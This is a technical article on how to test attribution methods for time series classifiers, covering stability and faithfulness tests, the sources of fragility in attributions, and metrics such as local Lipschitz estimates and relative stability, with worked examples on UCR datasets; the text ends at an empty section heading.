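# Testing attribution methods for time series classifiers: robustness and stability under input perturbation

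## Time series classifiers, attributions and the two kinds of perturbation test

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace or a short recording of an engine. A time series classifier is a model that assigns each series to one of several classes, such as faulty or sound. Accurate classifiers are often neural networks, and people can learn very little from a network's weights about why it put a recording in a particular class. Attribution methods try to explain a single prediction by scoring how much each time point contributed to it. Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to tell good scores from bad ones. They mostly use perturbation, which means changing the input, running the model again and seeing what changed.

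In the public dataset FordA, for example, each series consists of 500 measurements of engine noise. The tutorial *Engine Fault Detection* describes the classifier's task as deciding whether a certain defect is present. We call the classes abnormal (defect present) and normal (defect absent). The classifier returns a probability for each class, say 0.93 for abnormal and 0.07 for normal, and predicts the class with the higher probability. FordA has one channel, meaning one measured quantity. If a second sensor had recorded vibration at the same moments, each series would have two channels and 1,000 values.

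An attribution for that prediction is a second list of 500 numbers. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) writes the series as x = [x₁, …, x_N] and the attribution as r = [r₁, …, r_N], where rᵢ is the importance of time point i to the model's prediction. If the series has several channels, each channel has its own score at each time point. Some methods give signed scores, which show whether a time point counts for or against the predicted class, while others give only magnitudes.

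The attribution scores explain one prediction by one trained model, not how engines work. If the model classifies a healthy engine as abnormal, the scores should explain that mistake as well as they would explain a correct prediction.

### How the methods compute their scores

Nearly every attribution method compares the actual recording with a baseline, another input in which the information is supposed to be missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, lists the common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a random draw from the training set, or something built for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of an image.

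Unlike the other methods, saliency needs no baseline. It scores each measurement by the gradient, the rate at which the model's output for the predicted class changes when that measurement changes by a tiny amount, usually ignoring the sign. One backward pass through the network computes all 500 scores. However, the gradient only describes how the model behaves very close to the input. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so saliency rates x as nearly irrelevant even though it caused the entire increase.

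Integrated Gradients repairs this by collecting slopes along the way. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the recording x, typically in 20 to 300 steps, averages the gradient over those steps and multiplies by the distance that each measurement travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores then add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output on the recording and its output on the baseline. This property is called completeness. In the example above, Integrated Gradients returns the full 0.993.

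SHAP methods use the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and treat the time points as the players. Starting from the baseline, the real measurements are restored one at a time, and each time point's score is the average change in the output when its measurement is restored, taken over all possible orders. Computing this exactly for an engine recording takes 2⁵⁰⁰ evaluations, which is infeasible, so the variants approximate it. KernelSHAP samples subsets of time points and estimates the scores with a weighted regression. GradientSHAP averages a calculation like that of Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. DeepLIFTSHAP (also called DeepSHAP) extends DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer.

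LIME makes many copies of the recording with random parts masked, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

Occlusion is the most direct of these methods. It replaces one stretch of the series with a reference value, records how far the output drops, and repeats this for each stretch in turn.

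A toy model with two time points shows how much attributions depend on the choice of method and baseline. Let the output be the product of the two measurements, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and let both equal 1. Sarpong and Commey calculate that Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each point ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the points 0 and 1, because only the second point differs from the baseline. Saliency on the same model gives 1 and 1, and so does occlusion with zeros, since setting either point to zero makes the output zero. All of these attributions are correct, but they measure different things about the same prediction, and a user who sees only the heat map can't tell which one it shows.

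Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so a measurement equal to its baseline value scores zero, however the network uses it. If an engine noise recording swings above and below its average, its attribution will have gaps wherever the recording crosses an all-zero baseline. Because the method itself produces these gaps, they carry no information about the classifier.

### The four datasets

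Most experiments on this subject use the same few datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of 128 time series classification problems. The dataset sizes below come from Baer and colleagues, who also trained two standard network designs, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset.

| Dataset | What it records | Length | Classes | Training series | Test series | Test accuracy (ResNet / InceptionTime) |
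|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | engine noise | 500 | 2 | 3,601 | 1,320 | 0.937 / 0.952 |
| FordB | engine noise | 500 | 2 | 3,636 | 810 | 0.804 / 0.849 |
| Wafer | sensors in semiconductor production | 152 | 2 | 1,000 | 6,164 | 0.993 / 0.998 |
| ElectricDevices | household electricity use | 96 | 7 | 8,926 | 7,711 | 0.716 / 0.702 |

All four datasets have a single channel. On ElectricDevices, nearly three in ten test predictions are wrong, so nearly three in ten attributions explain an error.

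The four datasets belong to the 2015 release of the UCR archive. *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018) states that all 85 datasets in that release come z-normalised, meaning each series has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero is therefore the average level of the series, not silence or a dead sensor, and an all-zero baseline is a flat line at the mean. Overwriting a time point with zero is also the same as overwriting it with the series mean, although studies often list the two as separate options.

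Four datasets out of 128 is a small sample. Dau and colleagues advise researchers to test on the whole archive where possible, to avoid cherry-picking, though they concede that its tidy format is contrived compared with real data. Baer and colleagues defend their selection on the grounds that these datasets are among the largest in the archive and that earlier perturbation studies used them, which keeps results comparable. Comparability is a fair reason, but reusing the same datasets also means that a quirk of the Ford recordings can recur across papers and look like a general finding.

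### Two tests that share a word

Researchers use "perturbation" for two quite different experiments, and much confusion follows from reading results of one as if they came from the other.

In the small-perturbation test, the tester adds a little noise to the engine recording, regardless of which time points the attribution ranked highly. The noise might have a standard deviation of 0.01, a hundredth of the typical swing of the signal. The classifier still outputs abnormal with a probability of about 0.93. The tester computes the attribution again and compares the new list of 500 scores with the old one. If the recording and the prediction have hardly changed, the scores shouldn't have changed much either.

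In perturbation analysis, the tester computes the attribution once and uses it to rank the time points. The tester then overwrites the 50 highest-ranked points with a replacement value such as zero and runs the classifier again to see whether its output has fallen far below 0.93. A common control is to overwrite the 50 lowest-ranked points instead, which should barely change the output. Baer and colleagues state the premise that destroying information at important time points should change the prediction, while destroying it at irrelevant ones should have minimal impact.

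| | Small-perturbation test | Perturbation analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester varies | the whole input, slightly, without regard to the attribution | the time points with the highest (or lowest) scores, drastically |
| What stays fixed | the model, the attribution method and the predicted class | the model and the attribution, computed once on the original series |
| What the tester measures | the change in the attribution | the change in the prediction |
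| Good result | the attribution hardly moves | the prediction moves a lot for high-ranked points and little for low-ranked ones |
| Property at stake | stability | faithfulness |

The literature doesn't always separate the two kinds of perturbation test. *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) describes perturbation analysis as a way to evaluate the robustness of explanations, but one of its requirements is that the attribution should change considerably after the perturbation. This makes sense in their setting because they overwrite the top-ranked points to try to flip the predicted class, and they expect an explanation of "normal" to look different from an explanation of "abnormal". But a reader who takes "stability" in the title to mean that attributions should stay the same will interpret that part of the score backwards.

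A bad result on either test is also hard to interpret, because it can have more than one cause. If an attribution changes sharply after a small perturbation, the method may be at fault, or the network's output may be erratic around that input. If the prediction does not change in perturbation analysis, the attribution may have picked the wrong points, or the replacement value may happen to add evidence for the same class.

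### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. The prediction must stay the same because a different prediction can justify a different attribution. Faithfulness is how well the attribution reflects what the model uses. Plausibility is how well the attribution matches the parts of the input a knowledgeable human would have picked out, but neither perturbation test measures this.

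An attribution method can easily have one of these properties without the others. A procedure that returned the same 500 scores for every recording would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing. Plausibility and faithfulness can also diverge. Suppose a mechanic hears the fault as a knock halfway through the recording, while the network relies on a faint hum at the start that happened to accompany faulty engines in the training data. An attribution that highlights the knock will seem right to the mechanic but misdescribe the network. One that highlights the hum is more useful, even though it looks like nonsense, because it reveals that the classifier may fail on the next batch of engines.

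Some evidence supports this concern. In 2022 Mercier and colleagues scored attribution methods for time series on several measures, including sensitivity, which concerns stability, and infidelity, which concerns faithfulness. According to Baer and colleagues, no method in that study was consistently best across the measures. The evidence on plausibility comes from text, where annotators can mark the words that justify an answer. Sarpong and Commey report that on ERASER, a 2020 benchmark of such annotations, methods that scored well on tests of the model's behaviour often missed the words that humans had marked. The gap may be no smaller for engine noise, where most people don't know what the evidence looks like.

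For a trained network on real data, there is no correct attribution to compare other attributions with. There are two separate reasons for this.

FordA labels each series as normal or abnormal but doesn't mark which of its 500 points make it so. An engineer could mark the fault in each recording by hand, but the marks would describe the engine. They would show whether an attribution is plausible, but not whether it identifies what the network relies on, which depends on the regularities the network happened to learn in training.

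The other, deeper reason is that even full access to the network does not determine how to divide credit between time points that act jointly. We knew the exact formula of the toy model x₁x₂, yet it still supported (½, ½), (0, 1) and (1, 1), depending on the method and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed until someone has specified what "absence" means and which properties the scores must have. In practice the conflicts are large. Sarpong and Commey cite a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean identical rankings).

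With synthetic data, researchers can plant the decisive pattern at a known position and check whether an attribution highlights it, but this check works only if the network has learned to use the pattern. Real recordings have no known correct attribution to compare against, so researchers use the two perturbation tests instead.

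## Why attributions of time series classifiers can be fragile

Concern about unstable attributions began with images and tabular data. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations and showed that they often don't. On a toy dataset with two features, LIME and SHAP scores were steady for a linear classifier but varied a lot between neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. Adding noise to a picture of a handwritten digit barely changed the classifier's output but did change the attributions, dramatically for LIME and occlusion.

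Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to photographs that would greatly change the attribution without changing the predicted class. They found such changes for saliency, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb. Their control experiment, which nudged every pixel up or down at random, is closer to the small-perturbation test. At one noise level, an average of fewer than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 across 512 photographs.

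Attributions for time series can change for at least six reasons, and the model and the attribution method are responsible to different degrees in each case.

### Curvature and sudden switches

Saliency scores are gradients, so they change as fast as the gradient does. The second derivatives of the model's output, arranged in a table called the Hessian (H), measure that speed. For a small perturbation δ, Ghorbani and colleagues use the approximation

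∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

In a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w everywhere, so perturbing the input doesn't change the saliency scores. The next simplest model passes one weighted sum through a curve, f(x) = g(w·x). A small perturbation δ changes every score by the same relative amount, (w·δ) × g″/g′, so the heat map gets brighter or dimmer overall but the ranking of the time points stays the same. Credit can move from one time point to another only if the network has at least two parts that respond to different stretches of the series.

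The term w·δ also explains why random noise does less damage than a perturbation found by deliberate search. Random changes at 500 time points mostly cancel out in the sum, but a search can find changes that all shift the sum in the same direction. If the 500 weights have equal size, the worst case is about 22 times (√500) the typical effect of random noise of the same strength.

Many time series networks, including ResNet and InceptionTime, consist largely of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Before conversion to probabilities, the class scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each region of inputs and jumps at the border to the next. The Hessian formula does not capture these jumps because the second derivatives are zero on both sides of the border.

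A gradient attribution can jump when the input barely changes. For example, a model might output the larger of two peaks in a recording. For peaks of (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first peak gets all the credit. If noise changes the peaks to (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient becomes (0, 1). All the credit moves to the second peak, although the recording looks the same.

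This unstable attribution is correct, because the model's output is sensitive only to the first peak in the first recording and only to the second peak in the second recording. A saliency map that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of them. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that, for their photographs, saliency correctly measured the network's sensitivity at both inputs and the fragility lay in the network. *ExSum* (2022) gives a similar example with a decision tree that splits on one feature at its root. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, which may use entirely different features.

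The source here is the model, but the method determines how much of the switch a user sees. The scores for the two-peak model are easy to work out by hand, using zero as the baseline where a method needs one:

| Method | Peaks (1.00, 0.99) | Peaks (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Occlusion, one peak at a time | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
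| Exact Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the straight line from zero to the recording, but this doesn't make it more stable because the line never crosses the border. Shapley values barely change because they also count the output each peak would produce alone, which is at least 0.99 for either peak. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but two nearly equal scores don't show a user that the model uses only one peak at a time. The ranking reverses in all four rows, so Shapley values would appear no more stable than saliency in a comparison based only on ranks.

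The attributions would change less if the model were smoother. For example, the smooth approximation (1/k) ln(e^(kx₁) + e^(kx₂)) could replace the maximum, where a larger k means a sharper switch. With k = 100, the same noise moves the gradient from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73), but with k = 10, only from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). Ghorbani and colleagues therefore suggest training networks in ways that limit their non-linearity.

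Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be more robust than the model it explains. Someone debugging the classifier wants an exact trace from output to input, including the erratic parts. They suggest that explanations may have to be more robust than the model when someone wants to understand both the classifier and the engines, because that person needs the evidence the classifier uses consistently across similar recordings. I think this is right, but an explanation that leaves out the erratic parts is less faithful to the model at that input.

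Attributions appear much more stable in recent tests on time series than in early tests on photographs. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, tested a method that uses Shapley values to score whole segments of a series. They added noise with a standard deviation between 0.005 and 0.1 and kept only the cases in which the predicted class stayed the same. Across four synthetic datasets, the average rank correlation between attributions before and after adding noise was 0.99. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) likewise reports that the segment-level explanations built into its network, EXCAP, stay stable when noise is added to epilepsy recordings. In both cases the developers were testing their own method, and scoring segments leaves fewer scores whose ranking can change, so neither result shows that saliency or SHAP is stable on single time points.

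Averages can also hide large differences between individual series. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) shows DeepSHAP attributions for four synthetic series. In two, the top-ranked points cluster on the decisive burst, and corrupting them lowers the model's score sharply. In the other two, the top-ranked points are scattered across the series, and corrupting them barely changes the score. DeepSHAP may have missed what the model used in those two, but Wei and colleagues note that the drop in score also depends on how close a series lies to the decision boundary.

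### Baselines that carry information

Attributions that use a baseline also depend on the network's output for that baseline. Ismail and colleagues, whose 2020 benchmark comes up below, note that users of Integrated Gradients often set the baseline to zero, which for a standardised series is a flat line at the mean. If the classifier has learned that quiet recordings come from healthy engines, it will treat a flat line as strong evidence for "normal". The scores for an abnormal recording then explain why it is abnormal compared with a healthy one, not compared with no information.

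By completeness, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the network's output for the recording minus its output for the flat line. Suppose the network gives our recording a probability of 0.93 for abnormal. If it gives the flat line 0.10, the 500 scores add up to 0.83. If it gives the flat line 0.90, they add up to only 0.03, and a harmless change of 0.01 in the output is a third of the total. Dividing the scores by their sum, to express them as shares of the prediction, will then produce large swings that mean very little.

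Attributions also change, to a lesser extent, wherever the signal crosses the baseline. If noise pushes a measurement from 0.005 to −0.005, its Integrated Gradients score will usually change sign, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) does. The score is tiny before and after, but an engine recording crosses its mean many times, and a rank-based measure counts every resulting change in rank.

Attributions can change with the baseline the user picks, even though the model computes the same function. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cite a 2017 study by Kindermans and colleagues which found that most saliency methods are very sensitive to the reference point and give different results after simple transformations of the input. For example, suppose one network reads temperatures in degrees Celsius, and a copy reads kelvins and converts them to Celsius in its first layer. The two make identical predictions,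 but a zero baseline means the freezing point of water for one and absolute zero for the other, so Integrated Gradients gives them different scores. Standardising the data prevents this mismatch, but the zero baseline then becomes the mean, which can still be informative to the classifier. Perturbation analysis has the same problem, because a replacement value can favour one of the classes.

### Random sampling

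LIME and KernelSHAP can give different attributions for the same recording and model from one run to the next. Each run of LIME fits its linear model to a different set of randomly perturbed copies of the recording. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this variation as the most frequent criticism of the method. Papers on LIME often use "stability" to mean agreement between repeated runs. For example, *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable if repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results. This differs from stability under a small perturbation because the input stays the same.

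In *S-LIME* (2021), each attribution run on a random forest of 500 trees drew 1,000 synthetic samples around the same test point and picked the five most important features. The selection varied between runs, and even the top three features came out in different orders. Drawing more samples helps, but finding out how many are enough requires running the experiment repeatedly.

KernelSHAP has a similar weakness. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) reports running it 20 times on one row of a tabular dataset, with identical settings and a budget of 200 samples. The sets of relevant features had a Jaccard coefficient of 0.74, where 1 would mean that every run chose the same features. The paper attributes the differences to its choice of feature subsets. KernelSHAP first goes through whole groups of subsets systematically, starting with those that include or leave out a single feature, and draws the rest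 at random once the budget can't cover a whole group. The problem is much worse for an engine recording with 500 time points, where the first group has 1,000 subsets and the second has 249,500. With any practical budget, nearly all the subsets used beyond the first group are therefore chosen at random.

The best recent measurements on sequences come from business processes. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) explained classifiers of event logs, in which each case is a sequence of recorded activities. They took ten correctly classified cases from each of 22 datasets and ran every explanation method ten times with different random seeds. Their stability index measures how similar the explanations are across runs. For a neural network classifier, on a dataset of traffic fines with about eight events per case, LIME scored 0.89 and KernelSHAP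 0.93. On the dataset with the longest cases, about 152 events on average, LIME scored only 0.28. KernelSHAP scored as low as 0.23 on another dataset and ran out of memory on 12 of the 22.

LIME's stability generally fell as cases got longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for the neural network but only −0.16 for a classifier built from decision trees. So the effect of the sampling depends partly on the model, even though all the randomness comes from LIME. Yaacov and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they tested event logs rather than sensor readings. Still, they explain Lime's decline by saying that the linear fit depends more on the particular samples as the number of inputs grows, which should also apply to a series of 500 measurements.

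Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but the explanation still depends on which seed the user chose. For a small-perturbation test, the simplest precaution is to rerun the method several times on the unchanged recording. If the attributions vary as much across these reruns as they do when noise is added to the input, the test has measured variation from the method's random sampling.

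Sampling may also explain part of why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found model-agnostic methods such as LIME and SHAP less stable than gradient-based ones. Unless the seed is the same, LIME's explanations of two inputs differ partly because they use different random samples. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so it magnifies this noise when the inputs are close. But sampling can't explain all the instability they found, because occlusion involves no randomness and its explanations also changed dramatically.

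### Correlated neighbours

When a sensor samples an engine's sound fast enough, adjacent time points carry almost the same information, and a network can use any of them. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) note in *Don't Get Me Wrong* that points in a time series often depend on each other in complex ways, which is a problem for methods that score each point separately.

Take an extreme case in which two neighbouring measurements, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training recording. Four different models make exactly the same predictions on this data:

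| Model | Gradient |
|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | (½, ½) |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | (3, −2) |

The data gives no reason to prefer any one of the four neighbours, so how much the network relies on each depends on details of training, such as the random starting weights. Retraining can therefore shift credit between neighbours without reducing accuracy. The gradient correctly describes whichever model training produced, so the fragility comes from data that didn't determine a single model.

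The models ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ stop being equivalent once a tester adds independent noise to each point. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves the first model's output by about 0.007 and the second's by about 0.036. If the two are units in a larger network, the noise is roughly five times as likely to push the second across a nearby border where the gradient jumps.

Methods that remove one point at a time, such as occlusion, can give two neighbouring points low scores even though the output depends on the information they carry. This happens when both points carry the same information, because removing either one alone hardly changes the output. Replacing a single point with zero also puts a spike into a smooth curve. The training data may contain no such spikes, so the change in output may not reflect the point's importance.

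Perturbing longer stretches of a series instead of individual points avoids some of this fragility. Löffler and colleagues find overwriting a connected subsequence more intuitive for time series than overwriting individual points, but warn that subsequence tests can misrepresent importance when the relevant points are scattered or a series has several crucial stretches. Zhang and colleagues replace segments with linear interpolation, which avoids sudden spikes. They concede that their attributions remain sensitive to how they mask the series and that a masked segment can still produce an input unlike the training data.

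The total attribution score of a stretch of the recording is usually safer to rely on than the score of a single point. If noise moves the highest score from point 212 to point 213, the list of top points changes, but a mechanic reading the heat map would still look at the same part of the recording.

### Shifts in time

If the sensor starts recording three measurements later, the fault appears three positions earlier in the series, and a correct attribution should move with it. Comparing the old and new scores position by position would count this shift as instability, even though the model and the attribution method are both working correctly.

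Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by shifting series by one, two, three or five steps and keeping the cases where the predicted class stayed the same. They compared the top-ranked points before and after, dividing the number of points on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was 0.72 after shifts, 0.88 after adding noise and 0.84 after rescaling the height of the signal. They suggest the lower overlap after shifts may reflect the new positions of the patterns.

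Consider an attribution that highlights a block of 20 points and moves exactly with the pattern when the series is shifted. After a shift of three steps, the old and new blocks share 17 of the 23 points they cover together, an overlap of 0.74. The average overlap over shifts of one, two, three and five steps is 0.77. The blocks in the datasets may be longer or shorter than 20 points, but even a method that tracks the pattern perfectly could score close to 0.72.

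When an input is shifted in time, a fair comparison requires shifting the new attribution back by the same number of steps. A difference may remain because the network treats positions near the edges differently, or because part of the pattern has left the window. In both cases, the model is responding to something new. If the baseline varies over time, such as the average value of the training data at each position, the attribution method itself can cause a difference because the shifted pattern is compared with different baseline values.

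### Confusing time with channel

When a time series has several channels, an attribution has to identify the right channel as well as the right time step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether common methods can do both. They generated 70 synthetic datasets, mostly of series with 50 channels and 50 time steps, by combining ten designs with seven kinds of background signal. In the basic design, they added 1 to every cell in a box of the channel-by-time grid for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Other designs varied the box's position from series to series, limited the signal to a few time steps or a few channels, or used the box's position to distinguish the classes.

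They trained four network designs, including an LSTM, a temporal convolutional network and a Transformer, and reported results only for models with an accuracy above 95%. They compared ten attribution methods, including saliency, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and several variants of SHAP, with a random ranking. Since they knew where the signal was, they could measure precision (how much of the highlighted area was informative) and recall (how much of the informative area was highlighted).

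The methods generally identified the important time steps but not the important channels. When a time step mattered, nearly every channel at that step got a high score, whether or not it carried signal. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method did, and in many cases the methods were hardly better than random. An accurate network may ignore part of the informative box, which could explain why a method misses informative channels, but this is a poor explanation for high scores on channels that contain only noise.

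Another experiment suggests that the layout of the input contributes to this fragility. Ismail and colleagues fed images of handwritten digits to the temporal convolutional network in different arrangements. The heat maps were readable when each image was a single channel with 784 time steps, but harder to interpret when it was split into two channels with 392 steps or 28 channels with 28 steps. A convolutional network that treated the whole grid as an image also produced good maps. These results suggest that the model's handling of time and channels is a major source of the fragility, although Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mathematical mechanism as an open question.

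Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on the method and leaves the network alone. It has three steps:

1. Set all channels at one time step to zero, recompute the attribution and add up how much all the scores changed. Repeat this for every time step to get a relevance score for each.
2. At the time steps whose relevance exceeds a threshold, do the same for one channel at a time.
3. Multiply the two relevance scores to get the final score for each channel at each time step.

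Rescaling raised the combined precision and recall score of saliency for the temporal convolutional network from 0.331 to 0.399 on the basic box design and from 0.225 to 0.335 on the moving-box design. Both results are still far below a perfect score of 1. Rescaling also takes much more computation. With 50 channels and 50 time steps, and only the top tenth of the time steps going through to the second stage, it needs about 300 attributions instead of one. A variant that scores time steps and channels independently needs 100.

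Rescaling didn't clearly help SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, or GradientSHAP, which also adds noise. Ismail and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients are a poor starting point for rescaling. This would make sense, because rescaling measures how much an attribution changes after masking, and random sampling changes the attribution even without masking.

The remedy also masks with zeros, which suits the benchmark unusually well. One class has 1 added to its signal and the other has 1 subtracted, so zero lies exactly halfway between them. In real sensor data, zero need not lie midway between the classes. More recent work hasn't settled the channel problem either. The method of Zhang and colleagues accepts several channels but gives each time step a single score for all of them, and they list interactions between channels as a subject for further research.

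## Measuring how far an attribution moves under small input changes

A small-perturbation test turns instability into a number in five steps. For the engine recording x, they are:

1. Compute the attribution Φ(x) of the original recording.
2. Draw a small perturbation δ, such as noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each of the 500 time points, and add it to the recording.
3. Run the classifier on x + δ and discard the draw if the predicted class has changed.
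4. Otherwise compute the attribution Φ(x + δ) with the same settings and measure its distance from Φ(x).
5. Repeat this, usually 10 to 50 times, and report the largest or the average distance.

The distance between the two lists of scores is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the 500 squared differences. We write this as ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖. Some testers use a correlation between the two lists instead.

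Step 3 is a weak safeguard. A draw that cuts the probability of "abnormal" from 0.93 to 0.51 passes, although the classifier now treats the recording very differently. A careful tester would also discard draws that move the probability by more than, say, 0.02. Some published measures omit step 3.

### Lipschitz estimates and sensitivity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input and take the largest ratio within a radius ε of the recording:

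L(x) = max ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖, over all δ with 0 < ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of the change in attribution to the change in input, taken over small perturbations of that input. In the two-peak example, changing the recording from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) moves the saliency scores by 1.414 and the input by 0.01414, so the ratio is 100. A perturbation that just crosses the border where the gradient jumps, 0.00707 away from the first recording, gives a ratio of 200. The ratio grows without limit as recordings get closer to the border. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods.

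Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid the unlimited ratios by not dividing. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within the radius:

S(x) = max ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The measure stays finite as long as the attribution scores do, even for the gradients of ReLU networks. For the two peaks, it is 0 for any radius below 0.00707 and 1.414 for any radius above. The definition does not require the perturbed input to stay in the same class, so a change of class can add to the measure's value.

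Average sensitivity is the mean of the same distances over the draws. If one draw in 50 crosses the border and the other 49 change nothing, max-sensitivity is 1.414 and average sensitivity is 0.028. The maximum is more useful if someone might tamper with the input, while the average describes the effect of ordinary sensor noise.

A metric's name does not reliably identify its formula. For example, *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients, reports a "Max Sensitivity" that divides by the size of the perturbation, so it is a local Lipschitz estimate.

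### Dividing by the change in the model

All of these measures treat two similar recordings with the same predicted class as equivalent. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that the model may process the two differently. They trained a small network on a toy dataset and perturbed its inputs slightly. Some perturbed points kept their predicted class, but their internal representation moved far from the original and close to that of the other class. A faithful attribution should change in such a case.

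Their three relative stability measures therefore compare the change in the attribution with different things. The numerator is always the percentage change in each score, combined into one length. The denominators are:

| Measure | Denominator |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | percentage change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer |
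| Relative output stability | change in the class scores before conversion to probabilities |

Each measure takes the maximum over perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged, and a small constant stops the denominator from reaching zero. Despite their names, higher values mean less stable attributions.

The choice of denominator strongly affects the score in the two-peak model. The model's output is 1.00 before and after the swap, so relative output stability divides by the small constant and the score is very large. A hidden unit that compares the two peaks would change with the swap, so relative representation stability would have a larger denominator and give a lower score. I find the second measure fairer to the attribution method, but it requires access to the network's internals and depends on which layer the tester picks.

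Agarwal and colleagues tested six methods and a random control on three tabular datasets about credit, bail and income, with 50 perturbations for each of 100 test points. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad outperformed the other methods on the representation and output measures by 12.7% on average.

Percentage changes at individual time points work badly for z-normalised series, because the measurements often cross zero. A measurement of 0.001 that moves by 0.01 has changed by 1,000%. A few such points can dominate the denominator of relative input stability and make any method look stable, while attribution scores near zero can dominate the numerator and make it look unstable. Dividing the norm of the change by the norm of the original vector, for both measurements and scores, avoids both problems.

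Different kinds of input also need separate stability measurements. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) applies relative stability to a network that recognises human activities from skeleton recordings. The network has separate branches for joints, velocities and bones, so the paper calculates relative input stability for each branch.

### Which changes should not matter

Every small-perturbation test relies on a judgement that some change to the series is meaningless. Four kinds of change suit time series:

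| Perturbation | What the tester does | What the tester treats as meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | adds a random value to each measurement | fine detail that varies independently from point to point |
| Amplitude scaling | multiplies the series by a number such as 1.01 | the overall strength of the signal |
| Shift | moves the series by a few time steps | the exact moment at which a pattern occurs |
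| Warping | stretches some parts of the series and compresses others | the local speed of events |

Each judgement can be wrong. A faint hiss may be the first sign of a failing bearing, and warping alters an engine's pitch, which may reveal the fault. If the classifier relies on such a feature, its attribution should change when the feature does.

Amplitude scaling has a further problem if the software z-normalises each recording before classifying it. Multiplying the raw recording by 1.1 then has no effect. If the tester scales the series after normalisation instead, its standard deviation becomes 1.1, which never occurred in training.

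Perturbations used in other fields don't always suit time series. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study by Pawlicki that perturbed SHAP's inputs by adding Gaussian noise, inserting medians and randomly shuffling values. Shuffling the measurements in an engine recording would not be a small change, because it would destroy the order that makes the recording a time series.

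Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of how small a change is. A z-normalised recording of 500 points has a Euclidean norm of √500, or about 22.4. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically moves it by 0.22, and so does scaling it by 1%. Shifting it by one step moves it by about 10 if neighbouring measurements have a correlation of 0.9. A mechanic wouldn't notice the shift, yet it moves the recording about 45 times as far as the noise does. A local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the attribution by this distance, so the same change counts for much less after a shift than after noise. It makes more sense to report each kind of perturbation separately, and to undo shifts and warps before comparing attributions.

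### Radius, number of draws and scale

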